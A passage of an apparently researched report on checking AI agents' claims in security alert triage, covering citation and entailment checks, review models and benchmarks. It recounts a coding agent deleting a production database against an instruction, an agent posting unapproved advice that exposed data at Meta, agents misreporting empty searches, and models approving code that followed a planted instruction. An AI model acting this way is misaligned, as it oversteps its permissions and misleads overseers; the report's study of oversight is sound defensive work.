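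Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues found in *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) that later models in a chain often repaired errors. They ran 500 chains of two or three models on ten general topics, including photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each model received the question and all the earlier answers, then wrote a new answer. In the three-model chains, the average hallucination score (0 is best, 1 is worst) fell from 0.422 after the first model to 0.272 after the third. Of the transitions tracked for individual claims, 54.6% were corrections or weakenings, and only 7.3% made an error worse.

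Factual accuracy fell slightly at the same time, from 0.789 to 0.769, perhaps partly because 15.2% of transitions deleted a claim or "corrected" something that had been right. In triage, the deleted claim might be that no record shows an approval.

The published averages imply that GPT-5.3 always came first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 third. Part of the improvement may therefore come from Llama's way of writing answers rather than from its position at the end of the chain.

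The topics probably explain much of the difference between the two papers. A model can use what it learned in training to correct a mistake about photosynthesis, but not one about a company's data migration or the owner of billing-export-02. Hirsch and colleagues found that agents faithfully repeated claims invented earlier in the process, which also suggests that a later agent won't reliably correct such errors. Neither of the newer experiments followed an error from a workplace record to a closed alert.

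### When an agent's output comes back as evidence

Closing an alert creates a new record. In the billing-export case, the ticketing system now contains the comment "billing-export-02: owned by Payments, public access approved under SEC-412". A month later, the scanner reports the bucket again, and the agent searches for the bucket's name.

The comment is an excellent match because it is recent, names the right bucket and answers both questions the agent needs to settle. It also puts the correct bucket name next to the wrong approval, which hides the clue that could have exposed the original mistake. If the agent cites the comment, the citation will be real and will support the claim, but the only underlying evidence will still be SEC-412.

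The same error can spread further through a *runbook*, a set of instructions for handling one type of alert. If an agent drafts a runbook from past cases, as agents do at TRM Labs, a single wrong closure could become a general instruction to close alerts about this bucket. Stored investigations can also spread the error when software gives them to the agent as examples. Correcting the old wiki page won't correct these copies.

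An agent's output can look more reliable than it is once an analyst copies it into a report. At the university that Banstola and colleagues studied, analysts reused the agent's output in their closing reports in more than 90% of the cases where they used the agent. This is sensible if they checked the output first. But a later agent searching those tickets would find the text in an analyst's report and could count it as independent human confirmation.

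This loop follows from how search works, but its size in practice is unknown. The closest experimental evidence comes from Xie and colleagues' tests, where the planted notice spread as agents reused one another's messages within a single task. *EchoSpec* is also relevant because repeated claims kept agents from finding better evidence. Neither experiment tested what happens when an agent retrieves its own closed cases months later.

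### The person who approves the action

Many companies require a person to approve an agent's recommendation before software carries it out. This helps only if the person might say no.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes evidence of it in aviation, monitoring tasks and medical diagnosis, and notes that its strength varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on language models that audit code, summarises two ways people fail. They make errors of *commission* when they follow wrong advice, and errors of *omission* when they miss problems the system didn't flag. An analyst makes the first kind of error by approving the closure of the billing-export alert, and the second by never looking for a reorganisation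 notice because the agent didn't mention one.

Fluent writing may make both errors more likely. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that natural-language explanations make a model's advice seem more credible, and cites a review of about 60 studies on people who adopt AI advice without checking it properly. Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* found that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the task alone. People also rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide for themselves before seeing the recommendation.

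Most of that evidence comes from outside security, but the university study is closer to the subject. Two researchers worked as analysts at the university during 14 months of fieldwork and built the agent around the team's existing routine. The agent gathered evidence with read-only tools, then drafted a report. During the last four months, the researchers offered it to other analysts whom the managers considered experienced. These analysts used it voluntarily on real alerts and remained responsible for closing each ticket.

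How easily analysts could check the agent's work appeared to affect adoption more than anything else. The researchers changed the agent to attach a screenshot of each page it looked up, in the form an analyst would have used for a manual report. They estimate that the agent cut the time per ticket by 30% to 50% for the people who used it most, but they compared measured times with the analysts' own estimates of how long manual work took.

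This study partly supports the reply that experienced reviewers catch many mistakes. The analysts knew the university's systems and recurring alerts, wanted to see the evidence, and could redirect the agent or abandon its report. A screenshot of SEC-412 would show them the name billing-export-01, which the agent's summary omits, but it wouldn't show them a reorganisation notice that the agent never found.

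The reuse rate of more than 90% doesn't show whether the analysts checked the agent's recommendations. It would be high if the agent was usually right and the analysts checked carefully, or if they copied whatever they received. Controlled experiments weren't feasible at the university. A direct test would mix wrong recommendations into an experienced team's queue and count how many the team approved, but there appears to be no published test of this kind on security analysts.

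Banstola and colleagues cite a study by Kramer and colleagues of 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries that a model wrote alone often omitted critical details or introduced factual errors. When analysts and the model wrote summaries together, the work took less effort and the results were easier to read. An approver who sees only a summary the model wrote alone may therefore lack critical details.

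Even good reviewers miss some errors. Suppose a team receives 36 recommendations a day to close alerts, 5% of them are wrong, and reviewers catch 80% of the wrong ones. About 11 wrong closures would get through in a 30-day month. These numbers are invented, but a team can replace them with its own if it tests its reviewers with known mistakes.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the one its customers were using. The founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

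The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing, when it found a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to manage domain names, but it also allowed the holder to delete volumes. The agent sent one request, which took nine seconds, and the volume turned out to hold the production data.

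When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether the environments shared the volume. It also quoted an instruction it had broken, which prohibited destructive actions. The guess resembles the mistake about SEC-412 because in both cases the agent treated a fact about one object as a fact about another. In the PocketOS case, the agent acted on its guess with no summary, ticket or person in between.

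Railway's account agrees on the main events. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the token gave access to the whole account and that the programming interface deleted volumes immediately. Railway's dashboard, by contrast, already delayed deletions by 48 hours. Crane writes that users couldn't restrict a token to particular tasks or environments, while Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but the process for creating one didn't make the choice clear.

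Crane initially believed that his latest usable backup was three months old, but Railway later recovered the database and extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface. The deletion was very disruptive but reversible, and Crane noticed it quickly enough to contact Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. A wrongly closed alert might have had no visible effect that day.

The incident shows that an agent can turn an unverified assumption into a destructive action before anyone can intervene, and that a written instruction may not prevent it. It doesn't show how often this happens. The agent was editing software rather than triaging alerts, and neither account suggests that it had searched chat, tickets or a wiki.

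The agent's "confession" may not reveal what caused its decision, because the model wrote it afterwards, in answer to a question. In the TechRadar opinion piece *AI needs to show its work before it can fix vulnerabilities*, a co-founder of the security company Mondoo points out that the agent described what it failed to check but not what led it to choose deletion. The log of the deletion request is more reliable evidence, but it can't show the cause either.

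### The Meta advice

In the other incident, a person acted on an agent's advice. The Information reported it in March 2026, based on internal messages and an incident report, and a Meta spokesperson confirmed that it happened.

A Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum. A software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it, and the agent posted an answer without the engineer's approval. According to Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026), the employee who asked the question followed the advice. This exposed company and user data to engineers who weren't authorised to see it. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* puts the exposure at nearly two hours, while ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* puts it at more than two. Meta rated the incident at its second-highest severity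 level and said no user data had been mishandled.

Meta's spokesperson put much of the responsibility on the employee. In a statement to The Verge, reported in Futurism's *Panic Stations*, the spokesperson said the agent had only answered a question and the employee knew the answer came from a bot. A disclaimer appeared below the answer, and the employee's reply acknowledged it. The spokesperson also suggested that further checks by the employee would have prevented the exposure.

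If that account is right, labeling the author as a bot isn't enough to make people verify its advice. An engineer at Amazon likewise followed advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated wiki. At Meta, the agent's answer also appeared without approval from the engineer who had started the analysis, which removed an earlier chance to review it.

The reports don't include the advice or its source. The advice could have come from an outdated page, a misread document or the model's training, so it is unclear whether invented evidence caused the exposure. The employee who spoke to The Information said other security issues contributed to its severity, according to Privacy Guides. The person who followed the advice was looking for help with a technical problem. A security analyst whose job is to question recommendations might have checked the advice more carefully, or might have lacked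 the time with 35 more recommendations to review that day.

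## Checking claims against the source records

Software can check much of an agent's report before a reviewer opens it. The simplest checks compare two fields or two pieces of text and give the same result every time. Other checks use a language model to assess whether a passage supports a claim, and that model can also be wrong.

### Exact comparisons

A program can start by looking up every identifier the agent cites. The lookup needs to return found, not found or unknown, because a refused or timed-out request doesn't show whether the record exists. The program described in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) labels academic references as existing, unresolved or fabricated, based on how closely they resemble the best match in two databases. Its most common error was labeling fabricated references as unresolved. Ticket numbers are easier to check because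 they can be matched exactly.

Asking a model whether a reference is real doesn't replace looking it up. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models on 100 references, half of them invalid, and let the models search online. On average, the models were right 38% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The only model above 50% also rejected 88% of the valid references.

The next check is whether the record appears in this run's trace. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) proposes that the program running the tools sign a receipt for every call. The receipt stores the tool's name, fingerprints of the request and the result, the number of results, and selected facts such as a sender's name. The model never has the signing key, so it can't forge a receipt for a call that didn't happen. The receipts also expose an agent that reports "nothing found" when its search returned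 results.

Basu tested this on 1,800 constructed scenarios, two thirds of which contained an inserted error. The system caught 94.2% of references to calls that never happened, 91.3% of false "nothing found" claims and 87.6% of wrong counts. Basu designed both the system and the test, and inserted errors may be easier to catch than those agents make on their own.

Evidence can be genuine but belong to a different claim. In *Actions with Receipts*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out that a citation and a trace can each be valid but come from different runs, or from different versions of a record. Their design links the claim to the exact passage, the calls that led to it and the version of the source. When they removed one of these protections, detection of the attacks it was meant to stop fell to between 1.6% and 6.3%. For a security team, the version matters most if somebody edits a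 ticket after the agent has read it.

The program checks a quotation by searching the cited record for the quoted words. It can ignore differences in spacing, but it should reject a quotation if any word has changed. The quotation also has to be long enough for a match to be meaningful, since the single word "approved" probably occurs in hundreds of tickets.

Then the program compares the asset identifier in the alert with the one in the cited record, character by character. It should take the alert's identifier from the alert itself, because the agent's summary may leave it out.

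In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) hand-labelled 256 numbers from research papers written by AI agents. The agents' files didn't support 53 of them. Of these, 47 did appear in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. One paper gave 1.57 as the multiplier for an overhead in quantum circuits, but the only 1.57 in the files was the number of seconds a step had taken. A check that only looked for the value anywhere in the files accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. SEC-412 is the same kind of error, a real record attached to the wrong thing.

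The researchers built a stricter checker that uses no language model. It compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around each matching value in the files. It then repeats the comparison with slightly different numbers, and does not confirm the claim if any of them fits as well as the original. This checker accepted only 7 of the 53 unsupported numbers. When the researchers replaced its word comparison with one based on similarity of meaning, tuned to be equally reliable, it confirmed 21 claims instead of 57. The file labels differed in short exact terms, such as "std" for a standard deviation. Bucket names that differ by one digit would probably cause the same problem.

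The strict checker also failed to confirm about half of the supported numbers. In papers the researchers set aside for the final test, 19 of the 31 claims it couldn't confirm were sound. A security team that treated "not confirmed" as "false" would therefore throw out a lot of good evidence.

A date check compares a record's age with a preset limit, such as 90 days for a wiki page that names an owner. If the record has an end date, the check should use that instead. A one-year exception is still valid after eleven months, but Priya's "until Friday" may expire within a day.

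Last, the program compares the owner named in the agent's report with the owner in the system of record. For this comparison, the program must be given the role that "owner" refers to in the report.

### Features that return exact passages

Some of these checks become unnecessary if software, rather than the model, produces the citation. Anthropic's *Citations* describes one such feature, in which a developer supplies documents with a question and Claude's answer comes back with the exact passages that support each claim.

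According to Anthropic, the feature splits plain text and PDF files into sentences and locates cited passages by character position in plain text and by page number in PDFs. The developer can divide transcripts and lists into blocks beforehand, and the feature cites each block by number. With one block per speaker turn, a citation would at least lead back to the turn where "Speaker 3" made the offer.

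According to Anthropic, the feature can't return a citation to a document or location that the developer didn't supply. If the feature works as described, it rules out invented records and altered quotations. The company also says that, in its own testing, the feature's citations had higher recall and precision than those it got by prompting a model to cite. The protection against invented records and altered quotations doesn't depend on that result.

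The launch post by Anthropic (2025) goes further and describes the citations as the passages Claude "uses to generate responses". A location shows where the words are, but it can't show that the model relied on them or that they concern the right object. For example, the feature could return the sentence in SEC-412 that accepts the risk, but that sentence is about billing-export-01.

### Entailment checking

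A team can use *entailment checking* for claims that text matching can't establish, such as the claim that "Fine by me" means approval. In this check, a model judges whether a passage supports the claim.

The model receives the claim, the passage and instructions. It returns a yes or no, a label such as "partly supports", or a score that the team turns into a verdict by choosing a cut-off. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) publish the prompts for a simple version in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* The model gets the claim, the web address and the page's content, and returns 1 or 0 with a short explanation. In one of their examples, a claim describes a Taylor series as a finite sum. The cited textbook page is relevant but describes the series as infinite, so it doesn't support the claim.

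*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) uses much stricter instructions. The evidence must establish the whole claim, and the judge must give an exact excerpt from each passage. The judge must also treat a passage as irrelevant if it is about a different thing with the same name. That rule nearly covers the SEC-412 problem, although a model given the rule can still overlook the digit.

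Leung and colleagues tested eight models on 624 pairs of claims and citations, many of which they had deliberately corrupted. The models rejected nearly all claims that had been turned into their opposite and about 86% of those with the subtlest changes, including statements credited to the wrong person or organisation. They were worse at recognising good citations, rejecting between 18.3% and 47.0% of those that supported their claims, depending on the model. The more expensive models weren't reliably better.

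In ordinary use, where most claims are sound, these false rejections could outnumber the real errors. Suppose an agent makes 100 claims, 90 of them supported, and the judge catches 86% of the other ten. It would flag about nine bad claims along with 16 to 42 good ones, so between a sixth and a third of its flags would be right. All the test pairs came from one artificial report on general topics such as beekeeping and black holes, so the rates could be quite different for chat messages and tickets.

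The choice of checker can change the share of citations judged unsupported more than the quality of the citations does. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran five checkers on the same AI-written answers about scientific papers, and the share of citations found unsupported ranged from about 3% to 18%. Tests on 208 scientific claims that people had already labelled help explain the spread. Three of the five checkers are shown here.

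| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B, a small model trained for this task | 90% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| DeBERTa-NLI, an older entailment model | 25% | 97% |

None of these models is recent, but the trade-off between the two columns applies to any checker with an adjustable cut-off. Goo and colleagues offer a way to set it. A team collects *n* citations that people have judged unsupported, has the checker score each one for support, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. To catch at least 90% of unsupported citations, it flags every new citation that scores no higher than the one in position *k*:

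k = ⌈0.9 × (n + 1)⌉

With 99 known bad citations, *k* is 90. When a new bad citation is ranked by score with these 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it has at least a 90% chance of scoring at or below the cut-off. This holds only if new errors resemble the collected ones, so a cut-off set on medical claims would carry no guarantee for bucket names. The rule also doesn't limit how many sound citations get flagged, so Goo and colleagues flag doubtful citations for review instead of deleting them.

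A newer model doesn't remove the problem. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, the same evidence as their human annotators. The model recognised 95% of the supported numbers, far more than the strict checker did, but it accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones. All 19 were real numbers from the wrong source. On claims not used for tuning, combining the two methods worked best, and 51 of the 52 numbers that both accepted were supported.

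Entailment checking is less certain than matching text because deciding whether a source supports a claim takes judgement. Checkers are also hard to evaluate. *AtomCite* (2026) found that errors in automatically produced labels were large enough to reverse the ranking of competing systems. Its own method checks citations to pages of long documents and repairs the bad ones, which raised precision from 34.3% to between 87% and 90%. It retained about 92%, so the gain didn't come mainly from deletion.

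*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes SAURON, a system built at Scale AI that sensibly matches the checking method to the type of claim. It compares exact claims, such as a stored amount, mechanically. A separate model checks claims that need interpretation. It sees only the claim and the cited content, so the earlier reasoning can't affect its result. SAURON rejects any claim whose source it can't retrieve. In a simulated personal-assistant setting with no security alerts, it caught 97% of inserted faults and raised false alarms on 2% of clean runs.

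### Did the agent run the query?

In *Benchmarking the Agentic SOC*, Elastic, which sells search and security software, describes models that declare a file safe or malicious without having looked it up. Elastic tests whether models did the lookup, which can't be determined from their final reports.

The company plants a simulated intrusion in a working copy of its product and gives every model the same agent, tools and 21 tasks. The tasks cover seven skills, each tested in three versions that range from a clear request to a vague one. The supposedly malicious file carries the fingerprint of a harmless test file that antivirus programs flag by design, so a lookup always returns "malicious". The software records every tool call with its parameters and results. Human or model judges then score the work from 1 to 10 without knowing which model did it.

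An answer without the necessary tool calls can score at most 6, however plausible it is. That cap is fairly lenient, because Elastic advises against using a model for a task only if it scores 5 or below. A model could therefore answer without evidence and still avoid the warning.

Scores for alert analysis range from 3 to 9. Claude Opus 5 scored 9, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 7 and GPT-6 Astra scored 4, although Astra scored 9 for threat hunting. These are a vendor's tests of models inside its own product, with three prompts per skill. All the tasks concern one real attack, so they are weak evidence of how a model handles harmless alerts, which fill most of a queue. The billing-export agent would also do well on the tool-call rule, because it retrieved all five records before misreading them.

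### Staff-directory lookups in triage

Elastic's security team uses a directory lookup in its daily work. *Inside Elastic's agentic SOC* (Musquez, 2026) describes a fixed query that takes the email address from an alert and fetches that person's details from Workday, the company's personnel system. The result shows whether the person joined in the last 90 days, will leave in the next 90, or works in a higher-risk group such as the help desk. The team uses ordinary queries for predictable lookups like this because they are faster and cheaper than an agent.

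Musquez reports that the agents' verdicts agreed with the analysts' in 92% of cases, up from 60%, after the team added the Workday lookup, instructions for each detection rule, and the outcomes of 30 days of past cases. There was no comparison group, so the gain from the lookup alone is unknown. The lookup supplies background about the person in the alert but doesn't check who owns an asset.

Agreement between analysts and the agents is a weak measure of correctness here. When agreement was at 60%, analysts had stopped reading the agents' summaries, so their verdicts were largely independent. Now they read the summary first and can close a case with a button marked "AI Correct", so some of the rise in agreement could come from analysts following the agent. The agent is also prompted to treat past analyst verdicts as the truth, so a mistaken closure can influence the next one.

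### Checking the billing-export report

SEC-412 passes the existence and trace checks but fails the comparison of asset identifiers, so the lookup rejects the approval.

"Owned by Payments" matches the wiki page word for word. A date limit might rule out the page, depending on its age and whether somebody has edited it since. An up-to-date directory settles the question because it lists Data Platform as the owner. The same directory can show which team Priya belongs to.

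Priya's message is harder to deal with. The agent retrieved it, and a quotation from it would match word for word, but it contains no approval. The identifier check should return "unresolved", since she wrote only "the export bucket". An entailment checker should reject the message as proof of approval, but might accept it because she did write that the bucket stays open. It would be safer to look for a matching entry in the company's register of accepted risks.

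These results are enough to keep the alert open and send it to Data Platform. The next table applies the same reasoning to other errors. Its entries are inferred from what each check compares, not measured.

| Error | What can catch it | What misses it |
|---|---|---|
| The cited ticket doesn't exist | Existence lookup | A model asked whether the ticket looks real |
| The ticket exists but the agent never retrieved it | Trace check | Existence lookup |
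| The agent changed a word in a quotation | Quotation match | Existence lookup; trace check |
| The record concerns another asset | Identifier comparison | Quotation match; sometimes entailment checking |
| The record was once right | Date limit; current system of record | Quotation match; entailment checking |
| The agent names a former owner | Owner lookup, if the directory is current | Quotation match against an old page |
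| The agent gives "Speaker 3" a name | Comparison with the transcript's label | Any check, if the transcript already has the wrong name |
| The agent takes a report for an approval | Register of accepted risks; often entailment checking | Quotation match |
| Two records repeat one source | Search for copied wording and links | Every check that takes one record at a time |
| The agent never found the decisive record | Owner or exception lookup, if it holds the missing fact | Every check of the cited records |

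The last error is the most worrying in triage. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* tested five common ways of running an agent on security logs. In four of them, the agent dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records. A signed receipt would confirm that such a search came back empty, but not that the agent had searched in the right place.

### When the system of record is wrong

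The obvious objection to the owner check is that directories are often wrong too. Ownership data goes out of date, and a directory may be the last place anyone updates after a reorganisation. The check could then replace a correct name with an old one that looks authoritative.

Suppose the directory lists the right owner for 90 of 100 buckets and the wiki for 70, that their errors are independent, and that they never list the same wrong team. They will disagree about 37 buckets, with the directory right about 27, the wiki right about seven, and neither right about three. Comparing them is useful because it finds 30 wrong wiki entries, but an agent that always used the directory's entry would name the wrong owner for ten of the 37.

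A mismatch is good evidence that something is wrong, but weaker evidence of which record to believe. If the directory lists one owner and a newer record from somebody in a position to know lists another, an agent should report the conflict. For instance, the directory might list Tomasz as the owner of the invoice service, while a message from last week says that Ines has taken it over. The agent can report both names with the date of each record and ask Tomasz whether he has handed the service on. It shouldn't choose the owner by counting the records that name each person, because three pages naming Tomasz may all have been copied from the directory.

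The agent should decline to name an owner when the directory has no entry or lists someone who has left, or when two records conflict and nothing shows which is newer. It should also decline when asked who may accept a risk if the directory records only who runs the service. An answer such as "No confirmed owner; Data Platform last changed this bucket" is still useful to the person who has to find the owner.

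If an owner's name is in doubt, an agent can still send that person a question, but it shouldn't rely on the name to record an approval or close an alert. Once somebody confirms the owner, they should correct the directory. If they only note the correction in a ticket comment, the next agent will find the same conflict and have one more record to compare.

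## Review of the evidence by a second model

A fixed check can show that SEC-412 names the wrong bucket, but it can't show whether the investigator looked in the right places or reached a sensible conclusion. Some security teams use a second model to assess this. It challenges the investigator's findings and has access to the evidence behind them.

The word "review" covers three different arrangements:

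- In *same-context review*, the investigating model receives a further instruction, such as "check your verdict", in the same conversation. Everything it has already written is still part of its input.
- In *separate-context review*, a fresh run of the same model or another one receives the findings and the evidence, without the investigator's reasoning.
- With a *separate judge*, one run proposes a verdict, another challenges it, and a third weighs both against the evidence and decides.

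In the billing-export case, the agent's working note called SEC-412 "probably this one". A reviewer working in the same context starts with that guess, whereas a fresh reviewer gets the alert and the ticket without it and has to match the bucket names itself.

Models seem to judge work more leniently when it comes from their own conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate the same actions in the conversation that produced them and in a fresh one. In one test, the code followed a planted malicious instruction, and a model was five times as likely to approve it in the original conversation as in a fresh one. Telling a model that it had written something made little difference by itself. These tests covered coding and tool use, not triage.

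However, a fresh session doesn't guarantee a good review. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, inserted 150 errors into 30 pieces of code, documents and presentation scripts, then had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. The fresh session had an F1 score of 28.6%, against 21.7% for a second review in the original session. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, too close to the fresh session's score to show a difference. Song first reported a clear advantage over the single review too, but withdrew that claim after excluding a run whose records could not be verified. Every arrangement found less than 30% of the errors.

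### Slack's Director, Experts and Critic

Slack's security team began in May 2025 with a 300-word prompt for one model. The model compared data sources well in some cases but jumped to a convenient conclusion in others. Telling it to question its evidence had mixed success, so Slack made that questioning a separate task and divided the investigation among several model runs.

A *Director* plans the investigation and sends questions to four *Experts*. The Experts answer from their own data sources, which cover logins and permissions, cloud infrastructure, source code and configuration, and known threats. A *Critic* reviews the answers and passes the credible ones back to the Director. The Experts run on the cheapest model because they read the most raw data. The Critic runs on a mid-priced model and the Director on the most expensive. In Slack's description, none of the Experts searches chat,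 tickets or wikis.

The Critic first receives a summary of all the findings. According to Slack's *Managing context in long-run agentic applications* (April 2026), it can then inspect the work behind them with four tools.

| Tool | What the Critic can inspect |
|---|---|
| `get_tool_call` | The request an Expert sent, with its parameters |
| `get_tool_result` | The data that came back |
| `get_toolset_info` | The tools available to one Expert |
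| `list_toolsets` | The tools available to every Expert |

With these tools, the Critic can notice that an Expert searched the wrong field, or that the Director asked an Expert a question it had no means of answering. None of the four tools runs a new search. If a decisive record is missing, the Critic can point out the gap, but the Director has to send an Expert to fill it.

In one case Slack published, an Expert judged that a program was handling its credentials securely. The Critic reviewed the same evidence and found a credential exposed in the program's command line. The Director redirected the investigation, and staff passed the problem to the team that ran the service. Slack chose this example, so it shows that the Critic can catch an Expert's mistake but not how often it does.

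### What the 170,000 scores measure

The Critic scores every finding from 0 to 1. Slack published its scoring guide together with the results for 170,000 findings.

| Score | Label | Evidence | Share of findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9–1.0 | Trustworthy | Several sources support it and none contradicts it | 37.7% |
| 0.7–0.89 | Highly plausible | One source corroborates it | 25.4% |
| 0.5–0.69 | Plausible | Mixed | 11.1% |
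| 0.3–0.49 | Speculative | Poor | 10.4% |
| 0.0–0.29 | Misguided | None, or the Expert misread it | 15.4% |

The last two rows add up to 25.8%, the share of findings that the Critic, a model, scored below Slack's threshold for plausible. The true share of bad findings could be higher or lower, because the Critic may have accepted invented findings or rejected sound ones. Slack doesn't report how often its staff agreed with the scores.

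The guide also favors findings with several sources. A Critic that followed it literally could label the claim that Payments owns billing-export-02 "trustworthy", because the wiki page and the email that repeats it would count as two sources.

Slack raises the objection that a model's review may create false assurance, and gives three replies. The Critic runs on a stronger model than the Experts. Its instructions limit it to judging submitted findings, because open-ended questions lead models to invent more. It also has to assemble the credible findings into a timeline, removing those that don't fit and listing up to three important gaps. Slack argues that an invented finding can survive only by fitting the evidence better than the real observations it competes with.

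The timeline should help catch an isolated invention, such as a login at an impossible time. It offers less protection against a mistake that fits a plausible account. An approval under SEC-412, an audit that lasts until Friday and an open export bucket fit together very well, and the five records don't include the reorganisation that would undermine that account.

Slack's own sample investigation shows that agreement among Experts can be weaker than their number suggests. An alert reported that somebody had loaded a kernel module, a piece of code that runs inside the operating system. The Director noted that all four Experts considered the alert a false positive. That verdict was right, but the Critic's timeline recorded that one analyst had used a wrong field name and searched the wrong path, and so missed the relevant activity.

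### Five approaches on the same alerts

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* tests review better, because its researchers knew which alerts came from attacks. They built ALERT-BENCH, which replays recorded logs through Wazuh, a program that collects security logs and raises alerts. An agent starts with a single alert and must choose which searches to run before dismissing or escalating it.

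The main test used 1,247 alerts from a four-day recording, 225 of which were related to an attack. All five approaches ran on GPT-4.1 with the same search tools. The table gives the number of misses for each approach. The counts for ReAct and Self-Refine are derived from other figures in the paper.

| Approach | How it reaches a verdict | Attack alerts dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | A few searches, then a verdict | 91 (40.4%) |
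| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict | 115 (51.1%) |
| ReAct | Uses each result to choose the next search | 116 (51.6%) |
| Self-Consistency | Three ReAct investigations and a majority vote | 122 (54.2%) |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers its own checking questions | 158 (70.2%) |

Direct-Prompt, the simplest approach, missed the fewest attacks. Running three investigations and taking a vote did no better than running one. Chain-of-Verification did worst, although it used more than six times as much text per alert as Direct-Prompt.

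Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification both review their verdicts in the same context. The traces show that Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong verdicts and made 79 right ones wrong, while Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. Self-Refine mostly changed dismissals to escalations, which raised its false alarms from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification instead dismissed attacks it had already caught, which cut its detections from 121 to 67. In 74 of its 95 reversals, Self-Refine had retrieved no new record and only reinterpreted what it already had.

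Empty searches caused much of the remaining harm. ReAct dismissed 30.3% of attack alerts when at least one search returned something and 98.6% when none did, and the other approaches showed the same tendency. Across all five approaches, investigations that found no records led to 937 correct dismissals and 211 wrong ones. Attacks made up about 18% of these dismissals, the same as their share of the whole sample. The absence of records was thus almost no evidence of whether an alert was an attack, yet the agent nearly always dismissed the alert.

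### AIDA, step by step

The researchers then designed AIDA, which separates the investigation, the challenge and the final decision. Everything passes through a *ledger*, a shared log to which the system can add entries but in which it can't change old ones. A round goes as follows:

1. The *Strategist*, a model, reads the alert and requests a search.
2. The *Executor*, an ordinary program, runs the search and writes the result to the ledger. It records an empty result differently from a failed search.
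3. The Strategist can make up to five searches per round. It must then commit to a verdict and cite the ledger entries that support it.
4. The *Adversary*, a separate model run, receives the verdict and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning. It can object that the evidence contradicts the verdict or that something specific is missing. It can also accept the verdict.
5. The *Judge*, another separate run, reads the verdict, the objection and the evidence. It either decides the case or names the missing evidence and orders another round, up to a limit of three.

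The Judge needs more evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. It needs concrete signs of an attack to escalate, but can dismiss an alert only with a harmless explanation or a search thorough enough to justify closing the case, and a search that returns nothing isn't enough by itself.

In one example, the alert concerned a successful login to a mail server. The Strategist found seven logins to the same account within three minutes and proposed to escalate, with a confidence of 0.95. The Adversary objected that none of the logins had failed or come from outside the company's network, and that a mail program reconnecting would leave the same pattern. The Judge agreed and dismissed the alert, which was harmless.

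On the 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed seven attacks, or 3.1% of the attacks, and caught 23 of the 26 that all five other approaches had missed. It gave analysts more to review, escalating 18.4% of alerts compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the others. But attacks made up 18.0% of the sample, so catching them all would have required escalating at least that many alerts. Only 12 of AIDA's 230 escalations were false alarms.

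### How much the review contributed

In the paper's main test, the Judge overturned the Strategist 31 times, each time correctly cancelling the escalation of a harmless alert. It never caught an attack that the Strategist had proposed to dismiss, so the fall in missed attacks must have come from the investigation, before the Adversary and the Judge reviewed the Strategist's decisions.

The researchers also removed roles one at a time, on a smaller set of 300 alerts, including 54 attacks. The error counts below are calculated from the precision and recall they report.

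| Version | Missed attacks | False alarms | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | 4 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary, with the Adversary deciding | 3 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | 4 | 1 | 36,988 |

(Tokens are the fragments in which a model reads and writes text, and they determine most of the cost.)

The full system missed as many attacks as the Strategist alone, raised four fewer false alarms, and used more than five times as many tokens. The Judge's benefit was statistically reliable only in comparison with the version in which the Adversary decides. The gain over the Strategist alone and the Adversary's own contribution could both be due to chance. A team that worries more about missed attacks than about extra reviews could reasonably prefer the Strategist and Judge without the Adversary, though a difference of two attacks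 is weak evidence.

The Strategist's instructions may explain much of its success. The researchers told it that dismissing an alert is the more dangerous decision, and that in a scan the alert's contents may be the only sign of an attack, so finding no related events doesn't make the alert harmless. Scans for hidden directories and for weaknesses in WordPress, a website program, accounted for 220 of the 225 attack alerts. The researchers tuned the instructions on 170 other alerts from the same recording. They don't report giving the same advice to the five approaches that AIDA beat, so part of the gap may come from better instructions rather than from the division into roles.

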